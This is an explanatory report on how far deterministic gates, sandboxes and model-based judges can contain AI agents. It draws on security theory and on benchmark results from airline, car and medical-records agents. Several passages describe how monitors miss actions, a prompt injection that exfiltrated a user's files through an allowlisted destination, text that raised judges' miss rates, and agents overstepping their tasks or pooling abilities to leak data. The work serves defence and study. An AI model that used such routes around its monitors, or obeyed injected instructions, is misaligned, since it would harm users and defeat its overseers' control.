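# How far can deterministic wrappers contain increasingly general AI agents?

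## What is a deterministic wrapper, and when is a model only advisory?

A deterministic wrapper is software around an AI model that uses fixed rules to limit what effects the model can have. It always makes the same decision given the same input and recorded state. By contrast, a large language model normally samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different results.

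Wrappers matter because developers now connect models to tools that change things outside the conversation, such as booking systems, email and command lines. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

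Wrappers are attractive because safety need not depend on the model behaving well. If the rules are right and the software enforces them, even a confused or manipulated model can do only what the rules permit. The right rules are fairly clear for an agent that handles airline tickets, but much less clear for one with access to a whole desktop and instructions to sort out someone's finances.

### The path of one refund

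*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline. In one example, a customer wants to fly to a different city. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 18:00 the previous day. The airline's rules forbid changing such tickets, and forbid cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. It is now 15:00, 21 hours after booking. The agent explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it, the customer agrees, and the agent sends a cancellation request to the booking system.

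That request is a tool call, meaning a model's request for surrounding software to carry out an operation. The model produces only text, here the name of a tool and a reservation number. A separate program reads the text and changes the database. The wrapper acts after the model produces the text and before the program changes the database.

In this example the agent applied the 24-hour rule itself, after reading it in its instructions. Yao and colleagues built some of the airline's other rules into the tools, so a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error whatever the agent has concluded. They left others, such as baggage allowances, for the agent to apply from a policy document. The agent can break these rules by mistake. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, point out that the airline agent in a successor benchmark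 can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it was only in the prompt.

Suppose the developer moves these rules into code. When the agent proposes to cancel and refund the ticket, the proposal first goes to a gate, the part of the wrapper that allows, blocks or changes a tool call before it runs. The gate checks that the text is a well-formed call to a tool that exists. It then fetches the booking record itself, since the model's account of it may be wrong, and checks whether the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer, whether the flight has left, and whether the customer bought the ticket within the last 24 hours. The rules behind these checks make up the policy. If every check passes, another program issues the refund. If any check fails, there is no refund, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

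Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, write the gate as a function σ(a, p, c) that returns either "allow" or "deny". Here a is an action from a finite list, p is its parameters, and c is the context, such as the user's identity. Their theorem is that if σ works as specified, runs before every action, and contains no language model, then no sequence of model outputs can trigger an action that is missing from the list or for which σ returns "deny". This is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is all in meeting the three conditions.

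The definition of "deterministic" mentions recorded state because the context can include what has happened so far. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent has to pay a caterer and looks it up in the company's vendor records. The gate then fills in its rules from the returned record, without consulting a language model, and permits one payment to the account listed there. A successful payment uses up the permission, so an identical second request gets a different answer. Calls not covered by the task's rules go to the user, unless a more general policy already forbids them.

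A gate's guarantee holds only if its trusted base, meaning all the software and configuration it relies on, works correctly. Bhattarai and Vu include a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels information and checks where it may flow, the adapters that operate the tools, and an audit log. The airline's trusted base would also have to include the login system and the booking database. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language and monitor for agents, explains that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. *Agenra* keeps the agent outside the trusted base, so the agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals.

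### Gates and sandboxes

The airline agent is easy to gate because Yao and colleagues gave it 13 tools, and each call names its target. Hong and colleagues would class it as a domain-specific agent, which has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need. They contrast such agents with general-purpose agents, which take open-ended tasks and have broad tools such as a command line, a browser or a whole desktop.

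Single actions are harder to judge with such tools. A short terminal command can start a program that reads files and opens network connections, and the command's text may not reveal any of this. *Tether* (2026) notes that earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meaning and explicit targets, which terminal commands lack. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the agent submits its tool calls sees only the actions the agent declares.

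The other kind of wrapper doesn't need to interpret what an action means. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Anthropic gives the example that if passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

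A sandbox is a coarse control. It can allow or block access to the refund system, but it cannot separate proper refunds from improper ones. Developers therefore combine the two families, and some designs sit in between. *Tether* runs a command in an isolated layer, records its operations, translates them into simple actions such as "read" or "upload", and applies a policy to those actions. Both families also use allowlists, which name the permitted actions or destinations and block everything else.

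### Safeguards that only change the odds

Developers also constrain agents by training the model to refuse certain requests, writing rules into its prompt, and adding model-based judges, which are AI models or classifiers that estimate whether an action is acceptable. *Tether* reports that many commercial agents rely on such a judge to review commands before they run.

All of these can work well, but none of them rules an action out. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with the later GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models may well lower that share further, but a lower rate doesn't rule out violations. Anthropic reports that a classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, its programming agent, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.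 The company also tested one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, against prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads, or in a prompt a user is given to paste, that steers the agent against the user's interests. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but 5–6% got through when attackers could adapt and try 100 times, so a miss rate means little without knowing how many tries an attacker gets.

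Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can never close this gap. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, and an attacker can imitate any mark of where the text came from. They conclude that some text will fool the model, however well it has learned to tell commands from data. Their proof is only a sketch and doesn't estimate how hard such text would be to find, so it does not show that every deployment is in practical danger. But they need only the weaker claim that nobody can currently inspect a large trained model and certify that no such text exists. A programmer can inspect the airline's 24-hour check and certify that no text will fool it in an afternoon.

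A fixed rule is valuable because people can work out its verdicts in advance. Repeatability alone is not enough, since a classifier with frozen weights and no random sampling can also return the same answer to the same input every time, but nobody can say beforehand which inputs it will get wrong.

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for the company's toolkit for governing agents, bars language models from any role in deciding whether to allow or deny an action. Microsoft's reasons are that fixed rules give results engineers can reproduce, explain and test, and that they run fast enough to check every action beforehand, while a model-based judge adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Microsoft also acknowledges that any nuanced reading of text has to happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the policy. A bad fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, and a judge may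 catch a case that no rule anticipated. But when the decision depends on a judge, the guarantee is limited to the judge's hit rate.

### The reference monitor

The idea of placing a small, trusted checker between untrusted programs and everything they might touch is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force had asked a panel how to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported the panel's work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. Guarding the outside of the machine does nothing against such a person. A prompt-injected agent is in much the same position, since it too has legitimate access and can often write programs.

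The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to data, to another program or to a device, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

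- It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked, with no way around it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

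The study then applied the requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checker would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

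Agent wrappers can fail the same requirements. If an agent can edit the file that holds its own policy, the wrapper is not tamper-proof. If the agent has a command line, a gate on tool calls is not always invoked, because a program started by one approved command can act without making further tool calls. *Kairos* addresses this by putting its monitor at the boundary of an isolated system, which every input and output must cross.

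Anderson also drew a now-familiar distinction between systems that only answer fixed kinds of query and systems that also let users write general programs on the same machine. The panel thought it feasible to secure the first kind with 1972 technology and security-cleared staff to build it, but not the second.

### Degrees of authority

Engineers have long graded how much they delegate to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These scales measure how involved a person is, which indicates little about what the software permits. An unsupervised agent in a tight sandbox may be able to do less damage than one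 that works alongside its user with full access to a desktop. For wrappers, it is more useful to grade what determines whether an effect occurs.

| The model… | What settles whether an effect occurs | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| informs a person | The person's decision | A clerk reads the model's recommendation and issues the refund in a separate system |
| proposes, and fixed code decides | The policy, call by call | The gate passes any refund that meets its rules |
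| acts freely inside a boundary | The model, within the sandbox's reach | The agent writes and runs its own programs on a copy of the booking data |
| can change the boundary | The model, or whoever it can persuade | The agent raises the refund limit or gives itself a new tool |

The model is purely advisory only in the top row. In the next row, it is advisory about forbidden actions, since it can propose a forbidden refund but the gate will block it. For permitted actions, the model's choice is final, because the gate checks only whether the policy allows a refund, and only the model considers whether the refund is a good idea. The more actions the policy allows, the more the model decides.

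Even the top row depends on the person actually deciding. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of agents that ask for approval, and Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests may have been fine, but the company also observed that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. A person who clicks "yes" by habit has left the decision with the model. Advice given in good faith can also do harm, because people act on it.

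A system can easily end up in the bottom row by accident, because an agent doesn't need the authority to lift a restriction if it can influence whoever has it. Anthropic compares two of its products on this point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who are not programmers, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine, because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent writes still runs inside, and the company judges the loss of security minimal.

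### Two meanings of "contain"

People who say that a wrapper contains an agent may mean that no forbidden action runs or that no serious harm results. Bhattarai and Vu call the first "authorization security" and the second "overall safety", and they claim only the first for their design. They give the example of a user with permission to send email, who can send harmful messages that the gate will let through.

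In the airline example, the agent could misread several customers in a row who only wanted to ask about their bookings, and cancel all their tickets. Some of them would lose their seats. Yet every cancellation would pass the checks, and the log would show no violations, because each ticket belongs to the customer in the conversation, was bought less than 24 hours ago, and is for a flight that hasn't left.

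An outside researcher showed Anthropic a similar problem with a sandbox. A malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude Cowork to send the user's other files to an attacker's account through a network destination that the allowlist correctly permitted. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

Engineers can hope to prove that no forbidden action runs, at least for the kinds of rule that a gate can enforce, because the claim concerns only the policy, the gate and the calls that pass through it. Whether serious harm results also depends on what the policy's writers foresaw and on the effects of the permitted actions. An empty policy, for example, forbids nothing, so no forbidden action ever runs under it, however much harm the permitted actions cause.

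## Which rules can a deterministic gate enforce?

Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can make a denied action run, as long as the gate applies its policy correctly and every action passes through it. Developers have to meet both conditions in ordinary software, where they can make mistakes.

*Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running agents under fixed protocols, gives an example of a faulty gate. An agent can hand work to a second agent along with part of its budget. That amount is subtracted from the first agent's budget so that the two cannot spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version.

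Testing whether every action passes the gate is harder than it looks. According to *ActPlane* (2026), existing tests of such gates examine the agent's tool calls, but none checks whether a rule still holds when the agent causes the same effect indirectly, for instance through a program that an approved command starts. In the paper's tests, a gate that matched fixed patterns in tool calls gave the right verdict in only 86 of 190 runs.

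Even a perfect gate gives what Bhattarai and Vu call "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee". *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows the difference with a customer-support agent. An operator asks the agent for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the agent's role allows at most $500 per call, so it should pass the request to someone with more authority. When the refund tool had no limit of its own, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through. The agent could still issue a $500 partial refund that the customer had not agreed to, which the test counts as a failure.

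To block the partial refund, the developer would have to add another rule, such as one requiring a record of the customer's acceptance, which a gate can check for. Developers can keep closing gaps like this as long as a gate can enforce the missing rule.

### Stopping a program in time

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can stop it. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections are of this kind. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the run in front of it. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

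- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. The term also covers rules unrelated to danger, such as a ban on sending email on Tuesdays.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces this rule needs two states. It starts in the first, where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where it stops the program at any attempt to send a message. A violation would have to happen at a specific step, and the monitor acts just before that step.

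A monitor can't enforce the rule that a customer who pays for a service must receive it. Once the seller has been paid, the monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing. The seller never definitely breaks the rule, because delivery might still come. Adding a deadline in seconds would create a definite moment of failure and make the rule a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because stopping the seller's program doesn't stop the clock. Some safety properties are therefore unenforceable too. More generally, a gate can prevent actions but cannot make an agent do its job, which matters wherever inaction is dangerous.

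Rules against leaking information fail the first condition. Suppose an airline's agent must not reveal which passengers have a medical condition, and it emails someone an offer of early boarding. The email reveals that the person has a medical condition if only such passengers get the offer, but reveals nothing if everyone gets it. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases by checking one email, because the difference depends on what the agent would have written to other people.

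Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, as Schneider points out. One example is the ban on sending after reading a file, which stops harmless messages along with harmful ones. Bhattarai and Vu's design similarly bars an email from including anything labelled confidential unless a separate, logged step has first removed the label. The gate then relies on the labels being correct, but it doesn't have to work out what a reader could infer.

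A rule can always be made stricter, up to the point where the gate blocks everything. Such a gate satisfies every safety property but is useless. Later work therefore requires a gate both to stop every violation and to leave runs that comply with the rule unchanged.

### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger kind, the edit automaton. It can also withhold an action, let the program carry on as if the action had happened, and perform it later. The monitor collects withheld actions until the whole sequence complies with the rule, then releases them together. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

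Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One example is a rule that any run which does anything must eventually write an audit record. A run without a record could still write one later, so a monitor that can only stop programs has no definite violation to act on. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back every action until the program writes the record, so if the program never writes it, no action takes effect.

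Edit automata have limits too. They can enforce a rule if every compliant run keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order, because that is when the monitor can release the actions it is holding. But a run can obey the rule "close every file you open" without returning to such a point. A program could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open.

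A more serious problem for agents is that a monitor cannot withhold many actions without the agent noticing. As Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide against sending it. No reply will come unless the email is sent. Payments and bookings with outside companies are similar.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, builds this into a theory of gates for tool-using agents. Whatever the gate allows is final. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes its first payment, the gate has to choose:

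- If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that was about to pay and then confirm, as the rule permits.
- If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate cannot take the money back.

An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. The gate cannot hold it, so it enforces strictly fewer rules. Letting the gate replace the payment with another action doesn't help. A different action would alter a run that would have complied, and an equivalent payment would still break the rule if the confirmation never arrived.

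In practice, a developer would probably change the rule to require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that a gate can enforce. The developer could also change the tool so that "pay" only queues a payment, which software can still remove. Either change restores some of the edit automaton's power to the gate but adds a delay.

Ray's main theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule, without letting any violation through or blocking any permitted action, if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise violations from its memory and the facts supplied to it. The theorem excludes the rule that no run could satisfy.

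### An assistant with three rules

Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. It works under three rules:

- It may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- It may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It may not send anything after the user has revoked its access.

To enforce the spending cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, starting at zero. If the cap is c and the assistant has already sent s to a recipient today, the gate allows a further transfer of v only if s + v ≤ c, and then raises the total to s + v. With a cap of 100 and 70 already sent, it allows a transfer of 30 but blocks one of 31. The gate must get the date from a trusted clock, because an assistant that could supply the date itself could start a new total at any time.

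The revocation rule is even simpler. The gate stores one yes-or-no value, changes it when the user revokes access, and blocks every later attempt to send. The gate can enforce both rules by comparing recorded values, without interpreting anything.

The gate can check only half of the rule about personal data. It can look up the recipient in the approved list, but it has no recorded value that shows whether the text of an email contains personal data. "The man in room 12 who had the transplant" might identify somebody without giving a name or phone number. A deterministic program could search the text for patterns such as phone numbers, but it would then be enforcing a different rule, a ban on text that matches those patterns.

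The developer can then either ask a model-based judge whether the email contains personal data, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong, or tighten the rule until the gate can check it, for example by banning all email to people outside the list. The ban prevents the assistant from emailing personal data to outsiders, and nobody has to read the messages. It would hardly restrict an agent that only writes to an airline's own customers, but it would stop an assistant that is supposed to write to anyone on its user's behalf from doing much of its job.

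### Permitted steps that add up

A gate can enforce a rule exactly without preventing the harm that the rule's writer feared. With a cap of 100 per recipient, the assistant can still send a total of 1,000 to ten recipients in a day, and the gate will correctly approve every transfer. To guard against an emptied account, the developer also needs a cap on the daily total. Ray's theory covers such totals, and the gate could enforce one with a single extra counter, but only if somebody thinks to add the rule. Even then, a daily cap allows thirty times as much over a month.

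The assistant can also get round a cap by handing work to other agents. If it uses ten helpers, and each helper's gate keeps its own totals starting at zero, each helper can send 100 to the same recipient. To prevent this, the gates have to share one set of totals, or the assistant has to divide its allowance among the helpers, as in *Concordat*.

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes a way to make such a division hard to get wrong. The method uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent a program from using a value more than once. Spending from a budget uses up the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder, so the compiler rejects any program that tries to spend the same budget twice. Code with access to the function that creates budgets can still make a new one from nothing, so that function is part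 of the trusted base.

The same problem arises with abilities as well as amounts. An agent that can read medical records but cannot contact anyone outside the hospital cannot leak a record alone, and neither can an agent that can email anyone but cannot see the records. If the two can exchange messages, they can leak one together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves in general that when a forbidden outcome requires two abilities together, two agents that each pass a safety check can fail as a pair. Checking each agent more carefully does not help, because neither is faulty on its own.

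Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but adds a formal treatment for AI agents and measures how often abilities depend on each other. Among 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results together. This figure counts joint dependencies of any kind, most of which may be harmless, so it doesn't show how often agents combine their abilities dangerously.

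Schneider had found that two monitors working on the same program enforce both of their rules. This is compatible with Spera's result because Schneider's monitors observe the same run, while the checks that Spera criticises cover each agent separately. A gate that monitors what all the agents do can enforce a rule about their combined behaviour.

Spera also describes how to check a combination in advance. The check starts with all the abilities the agents have between them, adds whatever those abilities make possible together, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final set contains a forbidden result, the combination is unsafe. A computer can do this quickly, but someone must first have listed which abilities combine to produce what. For the hospital, that person must have noticed that the two agents can talk to each other.

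### Checking the policy itself

As developers add counters and conditions to close such gaps, the policy becomes a program with its own bugs, and a tool that finds them would be useful. One of its most basic checks would be whether the policy ever blocks anything, since a policy that blocks nothing is almost certainly a mistake.

Ray proves that if the policy language is rich enough, no tool can determine for every policy whether it ever blocks anything. Two counters that the policy can raise, lower and test for zero are enough, because a list of numbered instructions using them can imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a policy that carries out one instruction of an imitated program each time the agent acts, and blocks the agent when the program halts. A tool that could determine whether this policy ever blocks anything could also determine whether the program ever halts, which is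 the halting problem and which no general procedure can solve.

The gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to compute one step at a time. But developers lose the ability to predict, for every policy they might write, what the gate will do.

Ray also describes a more limited language in which a tool can always reach an answer. Counters may only go up, and the policy may compare them only with fixed numbers. An action that names one recipient may affect only that recipient's counters and a fixed set of overall totals. The tool can therefore ignore a counter's exact value once it passes the largest number the policy compares it with, which leaves only finitely many cases. It can also check one recipient on behalf of all of them, because recipients do not affect one another. The analysis could still take very long for a large policy, though the memory it needs grows only moderately.

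The limited language can express both of the assistant's exact rules, overall quotas, and a requirement to log in before reading data. It cannot express a budget that goes back up when a supplier returns a payment. Many ordinary business rules seem to fit within the language, so a developer who is willing to keep the policy simple need not worry about undecidability.

Finding out whether the policy expresses what its writers meant is harder. Schneider warns that the ban on sending after reading a file works only if the developer has identified every way the program can send, including obscure ones. Analyzing the policy alone will not reveal a missing one. Bhattarai and Vu concede that gate design is "genuinely difficult" and that no procedure can always decide whether an arbitrary action is safe. They recommend conservative policies with explicit exceptions, and accept that the gate will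 block some legitimate actions. That loss is reasonable for an agent with a dozen tools, but it grows with every new kind of task the agent is meant to take on.

### The price of a judge

For rules that depend on meaning, such as the one about personal data, the gate has to act on a judge's estimate. In Ray's set-up, the judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks everything at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks, in which the gate stops a harmless action, but increases misses, in which a violation gets through. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the information available to the judge fixes the lowest possible rate of false blocks for any given rate of misses, and no wrapper or committee of judges can do better with the same information.

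Catching nearly all violations can mean blocking most harmless instructions. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, 35 of which were attackers' goals. At one threshold, Google's small model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. When Ray set a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the method for choosing thresholds made every judge block everything, because the sample contained too few violations to justify a looser threshold.

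These figures probably overstate how much harmless material a good judge must block to catch violations. The judges saw instructions without the surrounding conversation, and many of them were small or old models. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, another small model missed about 6% of violations while blocking only 3% of harmless calls. The tradeoff between missed violations and false alarms varies a great deal with the judge and the material, so a developer has to measure it for the rule in question.

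The trade-off also appears in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage judge. The fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of actions that overstep the agent's task. The slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. It clears most of the harmless ones but also some of the overstepping ones, which raises the miss rate to about 17%.

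The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Whether a person has agreed to something is often a question of meaning, like whether an email contains personal data.

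Better information can improve a judge. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge initially missed 12% of a set of attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. However, Anthropic had found earlier that the judge did worse when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. This is consistent with Ray's theory, which guarantees an improvement only for a judge that makes the best possible use of its information.

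A fallible judge may still be better than human review. In another of Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers who saw the same commands blocked 143. Claude Code also applies most of its fixed permission rules first, so the judge handles only the cases those rules don't settle.

Over a long task, however, small miss rates add up. Suppose a judge misses each violating action independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that it catches all of 200 violating actions is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. In general, with a miss rate of β and H violating actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H.

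This calculation assumes that all 200 actions are violations and that the judge's misses are independent. If the agent instead takes 200 actions that each have a 1% chance of being a violation, and the judge misses 1% of violations, the probability that at least one gets through is about 2%. Misses may also be correlated. If the judge has a blind spot that covers either all 200 violations or none of them, there is a 1% chance that all 200 get through and a 99% chance that none do. A developer who wants to keep the probability of any miss below 5% across 200 violations, without assuming independence, would need a miss rate below 0.025%, which is 5% divided by 200.

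An attacker can also raise a judge's miss rate above its measured level. Ray added a short text to what the judges read, without changing the violations. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The text would not have affected the spending cap or the revocation rule, because the gate doesn't read it when checking them.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes with planted attacks, first without a gate and then with a strict judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a further comparison of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, the agent responded to a block by trying another approach, which served the attacker. Developers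 therefore cannot predict how a judge will perform in use from its scores on recorded actions.

An exact gate keeps its guarantee however the agent responds, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of proposals. Developers can use such a gate to put some limits around a judge. In Claude Code, once the judge has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve further actions. A simple counter can enforce that rule without error, but it counts only the attempts that the judge has caught.

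## How well do gates work on agents with a fixed job?

A gate can enforce a rule exactly if it can check compliance from recorded facts. Hong and colleagues looked for such rules in three agents with fixed jobs: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for electronic medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 security and safety requirements, or 74%.

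Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent benchmarks for rules to count. Only seven stated requirements that anyone could verify, and two of those gave rules for single tasks only. Of the other five, four tested customer-service agents and one, CAR-bench, tested an in-car assistant. They chose CAR-bench and the most widely used of the four customer-service benchmarks, τ²-bench, which succeeds the benchmark of Yao and colleagues. They treated each sentence of the two written policies as a possible requirement, which gave 120 for τ²-bench's airline policy and 18 for CAR-bench's policy.

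For a third field, the researchers first tried to work out the unstated rules behind other benchmarks, but those benchmarks were inconsistent. In one, the agent must refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", but must answer an almost identical question in another task. The researchers then chose MedAgentBench, which tests medical-records assistants and had no safety policy, and used language models to write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which lists possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, produced another 5,138 candidates, which sampling and merging reduced to 38.

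Of the resulting 226 sentences, 100 were not usable requirements on the agent. Some only gave information, such as that a customer's profile contains an email address. The other 126 were usable, with 51 requirements for the airline, 18 for the car and 57 for medical records.

### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues counted a requirement as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it.

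| Check | Example at the airline |
|---|---|
| API validation | Compare a cancellation request with the booking record, and refuse it if the ticket belongs to someone else |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
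| User confirmation | Have the software, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of text from the model |

API validation alone covered 61 of the 93 enforceable requirements. A programmer can write this kind of check, such as one for the airline's 24-hour refund rule, in a few lines. Schema constraints, confirmations and templates brought the total to 88. Only five requirements, all medical, needed more complex mechanisms to track the order of events or the flow of information. Much of the research on agent security has concentrated on these mechanisms.

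Gates could enforce 94% of the rules for the car, 82% for the airline and 60% for medical records. These percentages count every rule equally, so they don't show whether gates cover the rules that matter most. Enforcing a rule may also take knowledge that the programmer lacks. Hong and colleagues left ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules out of their gates because implementing them required a medical expert, for instance to list the right dosage units for each drug.

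The requirements that resisted enforcement fell into four main groups:

- **Manner.** The medical assistant, for example, has to stay neutral.
- **Invention.** The airline agent may give only information that came from the customer or from its tools.
- **Procedure.** The airline agent should ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip. A gate on tool calls cannot enforce this, because asking a question is not a tool call.
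- **Common sense.** The airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

Hong and colleagues suggest tightening the last of these rules by blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That gate would work without interpreting complaints, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the hotel I missed" would get no compensation.

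### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Hong and colleagues then ran agents on all three benchmarks, with another language model playing the user. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. In one condition the prompt was the only safeguard, and in the other, gates also enforced the rules. To count violations in the prompt-only condition, they ran the same checks but recorded each violation without blocking it.

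| Test | Model | Runs breaking an enforceable rule, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

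The medical agent in the table had eight tools, each for one kind of request. When it had only two generic tools and wrote its own web requests, as in the original benchmark, it broke rules in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a manipulative user. Narrower tools therefore reduced violations before the researchers added any gate.

With gates, CAR-bench's own compliance score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This score is measured independently of the gates, although it relies partly on a model-based judge. No run with gates broke an enforceable rule, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers counted only the breaches that the gates block, which guaranteed the result.

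Task success did not fall in any of these comparisons, despite the common objection that gates make an agent less useful. The gains were statistically significant for the car and the eight-tool medical agent, but those for the airline could easily be chance. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent often learns from the error message what it did wrong and then finds a permitted way to finish the task.

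### Errors that look like success

Gates can raise task success because some violations also make the task fail. In τ²-bench, for example, if a customer is not entitled to a cancellation, the booking should stay unchanged. The benchmark's cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, so an agent that wrongly cancels sees no error and may report success.

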